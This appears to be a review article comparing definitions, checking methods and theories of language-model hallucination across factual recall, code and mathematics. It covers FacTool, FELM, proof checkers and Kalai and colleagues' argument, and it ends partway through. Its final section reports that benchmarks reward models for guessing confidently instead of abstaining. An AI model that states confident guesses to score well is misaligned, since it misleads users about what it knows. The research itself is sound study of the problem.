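# Errors in code, mathematics and factual recall: is hallucination in language models one phenomenon?

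## What counts as a hallucination, and three ways to check an answer

In artificial intelligence research, a hallucination is a plausible statement from a language model that is false or unsupported. Language models are the programs underneath chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers use "hallucination" for made-up biographical details, broken computer programs and faulty mathematics, but they disagree about whether the word fits all three. Three short wrong answers show where they disagree.

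In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

A model that needs to load a JSONL file with pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables of data, may write `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")`. Pandas has no `read_jsonl` function, but the name looks right because it does have `read_json` and `read_csv`. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) lists this call among the errors that its benchmark (a standard set of test questions) should catch.

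Suppose a shop sells a jacket for $80 after taking 20% off, and someone asks a model for the original price. The model multiplies 80 by 1.2 and answers $96. The multiplication is correct, but the set-up is wrong because the shop took 20% off the original price, not off the $80. The original price was $100.

A model produces all three answers by the same procedure. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. But the questions differ in where the right answer could come from. A person's birthday can't be worked out from the question, so the model has to recall it from its trained weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call what a model can recall from its weights its parametric knowledge. The price of the jacket follows from two numbers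 in the question, so the model has to compute it and needs to recall only what "20% off" means. The finished text looks equally fluent in either case. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to fitting a model to a large body of text rather than to the token-by-token procedure, and point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### The rival definitions

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace the term to work on machine translation, where it first meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any sentence in a summary that the original article did not support, even a true one. Chatbots often answer without a source text, so researchers came to check answers against real-world facts instead. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023)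 include both kinds of error. They divide hallucinations into those that conflict with real-world facts and those that conflict with the user's input or with the answer itself. The second group includes some mathematical errors. In one of their examples, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but concludes that x = 3.

The broadest definition is in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, where Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) count every error a model makes as a hallucination, including bias and failures of common sense. They wanted to study errors in general from inside the model. They also saw little hope of agreement on a narrower definition, and cite a survey that found 31 distinct frameworks for the concept.

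Fan and colleagues, by contrast, call an output a hallucination if neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents it was given support it. They explicitly exclude reasoning errors, such as a model writing "1+1=3". Their definition follows *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which checks an answer against the model's input and training data and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the Paris games, to name the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not call it a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its choice of benchmarks.

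This narrower definition is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, so they require the model to cite sources and then look those sources up. As a result, their measure doesn't closely match their definition.

Researchers on code are similarly divided over the definition. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, call any program a hallucination if it does not solve the problem in the prompt, whatever the cause. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, reserve the word for code that relies on fabricated or unsupported elements. Under their definition, a call to `calculateSquareRoot()` is a hallucination if the library has no such function, while typing `pritn` for `print` is a mistake. They do not apply this distinction consistently, since their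 own list of hallucination types includes faults in a program's logic. The choice of definition greatly affects how many hallucinations are counted. Voronkova and colleagues classify about 78% of the incorrect programs in their data as logical errors, and a strict reading of Gao and colleagues' definition would exclude most of those.

Liu and colleagues try to bring these usages under one roof. On their account a hallucination is inaccurate modelling of the world, visible in the output, and nobody should use the word before stating which world. An evaluator has to specify:

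- a reference world, meaning the facts and rules that settle what is true for the task;
- a view, meaning the part of that world the model can see;
- a conflict policy, meaning which source wins when two disagree.

Together these label each claim in an answer true, false or unknown, where a claim is the smallest piece of an answer that a checker judges separately. An answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the policy gives the passage priority over the real world, but not if it gives the real world priority.

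The five definitions sort the three opening examples as follows.

| Definition | Invented birthday | `pandas.read_jsonl` | Jacket at $96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues: any error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues: no support in weights or context | Yes | Yes | No, a reasoning error |
| Voronkova and colleagues: code that does not solve the problem | Outside its scope | Yes | Yes, if the model writes it as a program |
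| Gao and colleagues: fabricated or unsupported elements | Yes | Yes | No, a mistake |
| Liu and colleagues: a claim that is false in the reference world | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reference world includes the rules for percentages |

Everyone counts the invented function as a hallucination, but they disagree about the jacket. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, whether the jacket error counts depends on what the evaluator includes in the reference world. In their example of a chess benchmark, that world includes the rules of the game, so a false claim about a possible capture is a hallucination. An evaluator could similarly include the rules of arithmetic, which would make nearly every wrong answer in mathematics a hallucination, although Liu and colleagues say they do not want to call every wrong answer one. The invented birthday is also a less clear case than it seems. Liu and colleagues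 set aside errors of incentive, in which a model answers confidently because training rewarded confidence, and Kalai and colleagues explain invented birthdays as partly that kind of guessing. The formal definition still includes the birthday because it requires only that the claim be false.

Kalai and colleagues count errors in both recall and computation as hallucinations, so they do not fit neatly on either side. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error. Their main example is a person's birthday, which no one could work out by reasoning, but they also include a model's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, when the correct answer is 1. The letters are in the question, so this is a computation error, much closer to "1+1=3" than to a wrong birthday.

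With this much freedom, a definition can settle whether hallucination is one phenomenon before anyone has looked at a model. The birthday and the jacket are both hallucinations if every error counts, but not if reasoning errors are excluded. Either way, we learn nothing about how models go wrong. The question is meaningful only if it is about causes and remedies: whether the same weakness produces both errors, whether a change in training that reduces one also reduces the other, and whether a detector built for one catches the other. Even under a shared definition, the answer to any of these could still be no. Liu and colleagues themselves argue that retrieval, which gives the model documents to read before it answers, greatly reduces errors on factual questions but barely helps in tasks that involve running code.

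### Knowledge errors and reasoning errors

Two plainer terms let us discuss the examples without first settling the dispute. A knowledge error is a false statement about the world or about what exists, such as the birthday or the pandas function. A reasoning error is a wrong step or conclusion from information the model had, as in the jacket example. A reasoning error in a program often produces a logic error, which means the code runs but does not do what the user asked.

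*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the same distinction, between knowledge-based and logic-based hallucinations, because the remedies differ. Retrieval supplies missing facts, while methods that make a model write out and check its steps address bad inferences. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 papers and reports, also records unsupported premises separately from invalid inferences, but counts both as hallucination.

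The line is sometimes hard to find. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that state a false fact in the middle of a long chain of reasoning even though they have the relevant knowledge, and attributes the slip to the influence of the surrounding text. This is a knowledge error by content, but its cause looks more like a failure of reasoning, and supplying the fact might not fix it. The jacket example has the opposite ambiguity, because the model may have slipped once or may have a settled misconception about what "20% off" refers to, and one wrong answer is not enough to determine which. It is therefore safer to sort errors by what the answer gets wrong and treat the cause as an open question.

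### Three sources of ground truth

Judging an answer wrong requires a standard, which researchers call the ground truth, and a checker, which is a procedure for comparing the answer with that standard. The three opening examples need different checkers.

**Sources and reference answers.** A fact such as a birthday can be checked against a document or an answer key. Short factual questions usually come with a reference answer, so the checker only has to compare the two answers. For longer answers, a common tool called SAFE splits the text into claims, runs up to five web searches on each, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. Fan and colleagues object that SAFE uses only the snippets a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because of an ambiguous phrase. Their own checker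 reads whole pages and PDFs. It agreed with human annotators about whether a source supported a claim in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Two humans agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases. The sample was small, with a little over 120 claims from ten answers.

A claim that passes this check agrees with the source or answer key, which may itself be wrong. SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, has an estimated error rate of about 3% in the benchmark itself, and Bang and colleagues found wrong reference answers in another popular set, TruthfulQA. Yu and colleagues note that if the task was to answer from a given document, missing support in that document is a fault in the answer, but if an open web search finds nothing, the claim remains undecided.

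**Execution.** Code allows a more direct check, because someone can run it. When Python reaches the invented function `pandas.read_jsonl`, it stops with an error, so no one needs to consult the documentation. But an invented function in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed, because Python may not reach it. To check whether a program does the right thing, developers write a test suite, a collection of inputs with their expected outputs.

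Passing the suite shows that the program gave the expected outputs on those inputs. For example, the general form of the jacket mistake is a function that computes an original price by multiplying the sale price by one plus the discount. It passes a test with a zero discount but fails any test with a nonzero one, so the result depends on which tests someone wrote. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies this: if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, trying them all does prove it correct, though few programs are that small. Voronkova and colleagues add that tests may be missing, expensive or unsafe to run, and that they are hard to write for user interfaces or for systems spread over many machines.

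**Answer and proof checking.** In mathematics, the easiest check is to compare the final answer with a key, which would catch the $96. But a match is only weak evidence that the steps are sound. Yu and colleagues stress that a correct answer can follow unsupported reasoning. A person or another model can also grade the steps, and a pass means that this grader found no fault.

A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, is much stricter. In Lean, a leading example, a small core called the kernel does this checking and, according to Lean's reference manual, nothing else. Other parts of Lean may search for a proof by complicated means, but the kernel has to check what they find. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, the assumptions that the proof starts from.

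That leaves the statement and the axioms themselves. The manual warns that Lean cannot check whether axioms added by a user are consistent with one another, and a false axiom allows a proof of anything. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* checklist therefore has authors confirm that their proof uses only the three standard axioms. It also has them consider whether the work proves what they claim. The kernel cannot check this, because its input does not include the informal problem. Lean would accept a proof that 80 × 1.2 = 96, which is true. The error in the jacket problem happened earlier, when the model turned the words into a multiplication.

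### Detectors, AUROC and probes

All of these checks rely on something outside the model, such as a document, a test suite or an answer key. When none is available, researchers try to predict from the model's own output or internal workings whether an answer is wrong.

Researchers usually score a hallucination detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers, so users still have to choose the risk score above which an answer is too risky.

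A probe is one kind of detector. It is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes and generates text, to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues trained theirs on answers they had already marked against reference answers. Such a probe needs ground truth during training, even if not afterwards, and it can learn any mistakes in the marking.

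## FacTool and FELM: one fact-checking method applied to prose, code and mathematics

In 2023, two overlapping groups of researchers extended fact-checking from world knowledge to other kinds of answers. In *FACTOOL*, Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) built a checker that applies the same five steps to factual claims, code, mathematics and citations. In *FELM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT answers from five domains and marked the errors by hand, so that others could test checkers on them. Both groups used versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from March 2023. Current models are far stronger, so the scores are out of date, but several of the failures came from the method and would remain with a better model.

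### FacTool's five steps

Chern and colleagues count an answer as factual if evidence supports its claims under a rule that suits the task. For a statement about history, the rule is agreement with trustworthy sources. For a program it is correct behaviour when someone runs it, and for a calculation it is ordinary arithmetic. This broad definition lets one procedure cover every task:

1. ChatGPT extracts the claims from an answer.
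2. FacTool turns each claim into queries, usually with the help of ChatGPT or GPT-4.
3. It sends the queries to a tool, such as a search engine or Python.
4. It collects the results as evidence.
5. It compares each claim with the evidence and labels the claim true or false.

To check a long answer to a knowledge question, FacTool has ChatGPT split the answer into claims of at most 15 words and replace pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense by itself. ChatGPT then writes two search queries per claim. In an example from FacTool's instructions, the claim is that Bill Gates is the CEO of Twitter, and one of the queries is "Who is the CEO of twitter?" FacTool runs the queries through Google and gathers the snippets from the results page. ChatGPT then reasons about whether the snippets support the claim.

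When the answer is a scientific literature review, each claim is a citation with a title, a year and a list of authors. FacTool searches Google Scholar for the title, assuming that a real paper will be the first result. The title and year must match that result exactly, apart from capitalization, and the model checks that the cited authors are among the paper's real authors.

In a mathematical solution, a claim is a single calculation and its result. If the solution contains 30 / 3 = 10, the model writes a line of Python that prints "True" if the two sides agree and "False" if they don't. FacTool rejects the whole solution if any line prints "False".

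Code is harder to split up, so FacTool treats a whole program as one claim. It has no test suite, so the model writes three inputs for the program and, separately, three solutions to the same problem. FacTool runs the three solutions on each input and takes a majority vote on the output. Chern and colleagues call the majority output the "pseudo-golden output" because it stands in for the expected output a human tester would supply. The program under test passes if it gives the pseudo-golden output for all three inputs.

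One programming problem is to count how many times the digit 7 appears in the whole numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. Below 100, the only such numbers containing a 7 are 77 and 78, so the answer is 3. ChatGPT's program counted the numbers instead of the digits and returned 2. When GPT-4 wrote the three solutions for the vote, they all returned 3 and FacTool rejected the program. When ChatGPT wrote them, two of the three made the same mistake, so the pseudo-golden output was 2 and the faulty program passed. The vote measures agreement, so a mistake shared by programs from the same model can go undetected.

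### Self-checking compared with tools

Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on ChatGPT's answers to 50 knowledge questions, 164 programming problems, 100 mathematics problems and 100 requests for literature reviews. For comparison, they had the same models judge the claims without tools, which they call self-checking. The table gives the share of correct verdicts when GPT-4 was the judge. The self-checking prompt included three worked examples.

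| Task | FacTool, per claim | FacTool, per response | Self-check, per claim | Self-check, per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 84.12% | 78% | 79.83% | 64% |
| Code | 89.02% | 89.02% | 77.44% | 77.44% |
| Mathematics | 98.24% | 78% | 92.61% | 65% |
| Citations | 98.39% | 99% | 44.75% | 49% |

Tools helped GPT-4 on every task, most of all on citations. ChatGPT got 153 of its 186 citations wrong. GPT-4 without tools accepted so many of these that fewer than a quarter of the citations it approved were correct. FacTool approved no false citations and wrongly rejected only three correct ones. Chern and colleagues trace such errors to abbreviated titles and unreliable matching of authors' names. FacTool's 99% accuracy per response is only nine percentage points higher than a checker would score by rejecting every review, because 90 of the 100 reviews contained a false citation.

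Self-checking was also lenient with code. GPT-4 alone caught 20 of 53 incorrect programs, while FacTool caught 41. (These counts follow from the published scores, which fit 53 incorrect programs, although the paper's description of its data lists 55.)

Search helped less when a weaker model had to interpret the results. With ChatGPT as the judge, FacTool labelled 74.25% of knowledge claims correctly, slightly below the 75.54% that ChatGPT achieved without search or worked examples. ChatGPT rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, even though the search results credited a man in San Francisco and ChatGPT repeated this in its reasoning. GPT-4 similarly accepted the claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, despite being given densities of 1.33 for Jupiter and 0.687 for Saturn. A checker with the right evidence can still make a reasoning error,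 because it has to infer the verdict from that evidence.

Self-checking can work well in some settings. In *OpenFactCheck*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions that lead a model to answer at once and then defend its answer, such as whether a large number is prime. GPT-4 got about two thirds of them wrong, but they report that it can identify 87% of its own mistakes when it goes on to justify its answers. They conclude that most of these errors came from committing to an early answer rather than from missing knowledge. A model is more likely to catch such an error by itself than to notice that a paper it has never seen does not exist.

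### Correct arithmetic in wrong solutions

In mathematics, FacTool with GPT-4 correctly judged 98.24% of the calculations but only 78% of the solutions. ChatGPT had extracted 284 calculations from the 100 solutions. Only 38 of these calculations were false, although 53 of the solutions reached a wrong answer. FacTool flagged all 38, along with five correct ones. At least one of these five false alarms was due to rounding. A solution gave 60,444,034 / 12 as 5,037,002.83, and the Python check accepted only differences of less than a billionth.

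For whole solutions, Chern and colleagues report a recall of 95.74% and a precision of 69.23%. Recall is the share of right solutions that passed (45 of 47), and precision is the share of passing solutions that were right (45 of 65). Since FacTool had flagged every false calculation, the 20 wrong solutions that passed can't have contained one among the claims it checked. More than a third of the wrong solutions would therefore have passed however well FacTool checked the arithmetic.

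The choice of problems probably made this share smaller. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school word problems in which researchers had replaced the original numbers with much larger ones. Larger numbers make multiplication errors more likely, and those are the errors FacTool can find.

In one of the problems, Kylar buys 5,364,765 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that, or $3. Kylar therefore pays $5 for 2,682,383 glasses and $3 for the other 2,682,382, a total of $21,459,061. ChatGPT used x for the number of full-price glasses and correctly wrote the total cost as 2x + 16,094,295. It then set the total cost to 5,364,765 × 5 = 26,823,825, the price with no discount, when it should have set x to 2,682,383. Solving for x, it found that every glass was full price, and it gave $26,823,825 as the answer. FacTool passed the solution because this multiplication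 and every other calculation it tested were correct.

FacTool did check the equation for the total cost, which ChatGPT had extracted as a claim even though its instructions excluded calculations with unknowns. Because GPT-4 had no independent value for the total, it wrote a snippet that set x to 5 and compared the result with 16,094,305. That number is the same expression already worked out for x = 5, so the test could only print "True".

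The $96 jacket would pass for the same reason, because 80 × 1.2 is indeed 96.

FacTool also judged 78% of responses to knowledge questions correctly, but most of its mistakes there were false alarms. It rejected 9 of 23 right answers and missed 2 of 27 wrong ones. An answer contained nearly five claims on average, and wrongly marking one claim as false was enough to reject the whole answer. Better search results or a better judge would reduce these false alarms. In mathematics, the errors FacTool misses are in the steps between the calculations, which it never extracts, so a more accurate calculator would not help.

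This difference is partly due to how the answers were labelled. For knowledge questions, Chern and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if any of its claims was wrong, so an answer with only true claims was correct by definition. For mathematics, they compared the final answer with a key, which can show that the answer is wrong even when all the claims leading to it are true.

The code check also missed errors that its test inputs didn't expose. One problem asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and ChatGPT's program recognised only lowercase vowels. All three of GPT-4's solutions handled capitals correctly, but GPT-4's three test words, "encyclopedia", "rhythm" and "beautiful", were all lowercase, so the program passed. It failed the human-written test suite that served as ground truth.

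Another problem asks for a number in binary with "db" at each end. This time GPT-4 chose an input that triggers the bug, the number 0, for which the right output is "db0db". All three of its solutions returned "dbdb", and so did ChatGPT's program, so the faulty program passed the vote. Unlike the vowel counter's error, this one could not have been caught with more varied inputs, because the reference solutions had the same bug.

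Chern and colleagues then used FacTool to rank five chatbots. GPT-4 came first, with 43.33% of its answers passing. For the ten mathematics problems, a pass meant only that the calculations were correct.

### FELM's five domains

FELM covers a wider range of text than FacTool's tests, but it contains no code. Chen and colleagues collected 847 ChatGPT responses on world knowledge, science and technology, writing and recommendation, mathematics, and reasoning, and divided them into 4,425 segments, many of them single sentences. They first tried crowd workers but had difficulty getting high-quality annotations, so they used six experts, including some of themselves. Two experts judged each response, and a reviewer helped settle disagreements.

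FELM then tests whether language models can find the errors. It scores a detector by its F1, which combines the share of flagged segments that are wrong with the share of wrong segments that the detector flags. A perfect score is 100. The table shows GPT-4's F1 with only the question and the answer, with an instruction to reason first, and with text from relevant web pages.

| Domain | Responses | Annotator agreement | GPT-4 alone | Reasoning first | With web text |
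|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 184 | 81.5% | 40.2 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Science and technology | 125 | 87.7% | 19.7 | 25.2 | 34.7 |
| Writing and recommendation | 136 | 96.6% | 22.3 | 26.2 | 52.2 |
| Mathematics | 194 | 94.2% | 38.1 | 38.4 | Not tested |
| Reasoning | 208 | 94.5% | 51.9 | 63.8 | Not tested |

The experts agreed less often about world knowledge than about mathematics or reasoning, probably because an annotator can rework a calculation but has to find a source for a fact and then decide whether to trust it. Raw agreement also depends on how common errors are, since two annotators will usually agree if almost everything is correct. Science and reasoning make a fairer comparison because their error rates were similar, at about 15% and 14% of segments, and the experts still agreed less often about science. The need for sources does not explain why agreement was highest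 for writing and recommendation, where facts also have to be looked up.

GPT-4 by itself was best at finding errors in reasoning, where the question usually supplies everything needed to check the answer. It did much worse on mathematics, even though those questions are also self-contained. The reasoning questions were mostly grade-school word problems, while the mathematics questions came largely from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Difficulty therefore seems to matter as well as the type of error. Telling GPT-4 to reason first added nearly 12 points in reasoning and almost nothing in mathematics.

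Giving GPT-4 web text raised its overall F1 from 35.4 to 48.3. The gain was largest in writing and recommendation, at about 30 points. Chen and colleagues supplied the passages from links their annotators had saved, so GPT-4 did not have to search for them. Even with this help, it missed about 60% of the errors in world knowledge. Chen and colleagues had no reference pages for mathematics or reasoning, so FELM doesn't show whether retrieval would have helped there.

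ChatGPT did far worse as a detector, with an overall F1 of 4.9 without help. ChatGPT had made all the errors in FELM, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has particular trouble recognising its own mistakes. This fits FacTool, where self-checking was lenient, but ChatGPT was also a weaker model than GPT-4.

FELM's annotators gave every error a type, but they had to label every error in two of the five domains, mathematics and reasoning, as a reasoning error. A misremembered formula would get the same label as a correct formula applied badly. In one example, ChatGPT had to pick the odd one out from inch, kilogram, centimeter and yard. It chose yard, saying that a yard measures distance while the others measure length or weight. FELM labels this a reasoning error, although it could equally be confusion about what a yard is. The labels therefore cannot be used to test whether knowledge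 errors differ from reasoning errors in mathematics.

### Claims that depend on earlier claims

Chen and colleagues also tried splitting segments into smaller claims, as FacTool does. They abandoned this for mathematics and reasoning because the sentences depended too strongly on one another to be split into self-contained claims. For prose, splitting raised GPT-4's F1 from 19.7 to 28.8 in science and technology, but lowered it from 22.3 to 7.3 in writing and recommendation.

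*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) illustrates this dependence with the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The step "p² is even" is justified only because an earlier step established that p² = 2q². A checker that receives "p² is even" by itself cannot judge it, since p could be any number, whereas it needs no such context to check a claim such as "Jupiter is the largest planet".

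Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, turned this observation into a stricter standard. They call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the earlier claims, the question and an agreed body of knowledge. A true statement fails this standard if its justification is missing.

In the main example, a model has to find p + q for points on a straight line. It works out the slope in two ways, sets the two expressions equal and correctly finds that p = 8. It then mistakenly gets q = −16.5 instead of −21.5. An earlier filtering method, which scores each claim separately, removes the wrong value of q. But it also removes the second expression for the slope and keeps the next line, which begins "Setting these equal". Every remaining claim is true, but the reader can't follow the solution.

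To avoid this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues have GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims rely on which. Their method works as follows:

1. It gives each claim a risk score, based on how often the claim reappears when GPT-4 answers the same question five more times.
2. It removes claims whose risk is above a threshold.
3. It also removes any claim that relies on a removed one.

They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses answers people have already marked. If a user accepts an error rate of α, the filtered answer is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over questions of the same kind.

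On problems from MATH, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. A GPT model also received the filtered solutions and had to fill in the gaps. At the strictest setting, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the filter respected the dependencies between claims, but only to 26% when the filter judged each claim separately.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw the same graphs for biographies, but the results were nonsensical. Some contained cycles, in which claims depend on themselves. One would expect this if the facts in a biography are mostly independent, since a person's birthplace does not follow from their profession. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies such graphs to scientific text, so the boundary is not simply between prose and mathematics. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing the graphs for long solutions, where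 a checker would need them most.

The contrast explains why the same claim-by-claim method works better for recalled facts than for derivations. But it is a contrast in how the finished text fits together, and the model could still have produced both kinds of error in the same way.

### Checkers since 2023

Some later projects narrowed the task. Wang and colleagues built OpenFactCheck partly from the FacTool and FELM data, but used only the knowledge questions and left out reasoning errors. Even on these questions, the checkers had trouble finding false claims. On FELM's world-knowledge claims, FacTool with GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 0.43 out of 1 for detecting false claims, the same as a checker would get by calling every claim false. The best system they tested, Factcheck-GPT with GPT-4, scored 0.49.

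Other papers kept the wide range and added tools. *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector* (2024) has a model choose among a search engine, a calculator, a code interpreter and two other checkers, one of which looks for irrelevant or self-contradictory answers. *T1* (2025) uses a document to check facts and Python to check mathematics. Its Python code has to test whether the whole solution answers the question, so it might catch a mistake like the one about the glasses.

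*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) goes further by solving the problem again with a suitable tool and comparing the two answers. A checker that worked out the price of Kylar's glasses correctly would find that the answers differed by more than $5 million. VerifiAgent judged 96% of solutions correctly on GSM8K, the original version of FacTool's word problems, and 85% on MATH. A plain prompt to check the solution, with no tools, scored 93% and 75%. On HotpotQA, whose factual questions require combining information from several documents, VerifiAgent scored only 61% and the plain prompt 56%.

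Checking an answer by solving the problem again works only if the checker can solve the problem. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to check MATH solutions by o3-mini, a stronger model, and had o3-mini try again after each rejection. Accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 88.3%, while a majority vote among several of o3-mini's answers reached 91.1%.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how much tools help a language model judge answers in each domain. The model picks the better of two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. It can use a fact-checker based on SAFE, a code interpreter, and a version of the interpreter restricted to checking mathematics, especially arithmetic.

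The tools made the biggest difference for code. A judge using ArenaHard, a strong judging prompt, chose the correct program only 38% of the time without tools, which is worse than guessing, and 72% of the time with them. The incorrect programs were all by GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may favour text that resembles their own. For long factual answers, tools raised the score of a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%, but raised ArenaHard's only from 78% to 80%, because its more careful prompt had already brought most of the benefit.

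In mathematics, the judges with tools scored only about 56%, and ArenaHard without tools did better than all of them. GPT-4o had failed to solve these problems, so they were especially hard for a judge based on the same model. The evidence is mixed, because the judges with tools beat ArenaHard on a second mathematics set. Still, the weak result on the first set is consistent with FacTool's, since a tool that mainly checks arithmetic will miss an error in how a problem was set up.

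Another approach is to train one detector on several kinds of text, and *OpenHalDet* similarly tests detectors across domains. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) introduces a fairly small model that marks the exact words in an answer that the available material does not support. It covers documents, software tool output and coding agents' answers, but not mathematics. On the coding agents' answers, it reached an F1 of 0.602 for locating the unsupported words. LettuceDetect-large, an existing detector, scored 0.172, and gpt-oss-120b, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 0.212 with instructions written for the task. One model could therefore handle both prose and code, although the two existing models did poorly on code.

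## Obscure facts: why models guess when they do not know

Even a detector that works on both prose and code would not show that the errors have a common cause. The best-known argument that they do comes from Kalai and colleagues, who put the birthday question to DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They offer an explanation for each of the two main stages of training. Pretraining fits a model to a huge body of text, producing a base model, and post-training turns the base model into an assistant. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to remove them in post-training.

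### Writing valid statements and recognising them

The first argument links producing valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. All the plausible statements a model might make fall into two sets, the valid ones (V) and the errors (E). The argument assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Real training text also contains errors, so this assumption makes the model's task easier.

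Now imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are random picks from E. A base model can take this quiz because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model:

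err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- mis is the share of quiz items the model classifies wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the probability that the training source gives to the same statements.

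A model that has never seen a particular birthday gives each of the 365 possible dates, one right and 364 wrong, a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. That classification is incorrect only for the true date, which makes mis one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

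The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model puts an error above the threshold, it generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which adds directly to err. If the model puts valid statements below the threshold, the proof uses calibration. A calibrated model gives statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training source does. The valid ones can receive a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

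Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. If δ were large, the model could reduce this penalty just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Post-training does not tend to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which the base model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning is not. The bound therefore limits base models, but a finished chatbot can avoid it if it is poorly calibrated.

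### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern. For example, one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the quiz with the singleton rate, which is easier to calculate. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 10 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 10%.

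Suppose the training text contains a billion birthday statements, and 200 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%, so about one in five further statements from the same source would be about a person whose birthday the training text never mentions. For these people, the model can only guess or output "I don't know", but if the source usually states a date, a calibrated model has to state one about as often.

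With s for the singleton rate and N for the number of training examples, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. In the example, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs only about 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly tight. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.9 and the bound would be useless.

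The number of singletons indicates how many other facts the training text left out. The singletons themselves are not necessarily the facts a model gets wrong, since it may well remember a date it read once. The theory also fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear over and over in training text.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain by answering "I don't know". The second argument is that most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including abstaining, earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns.

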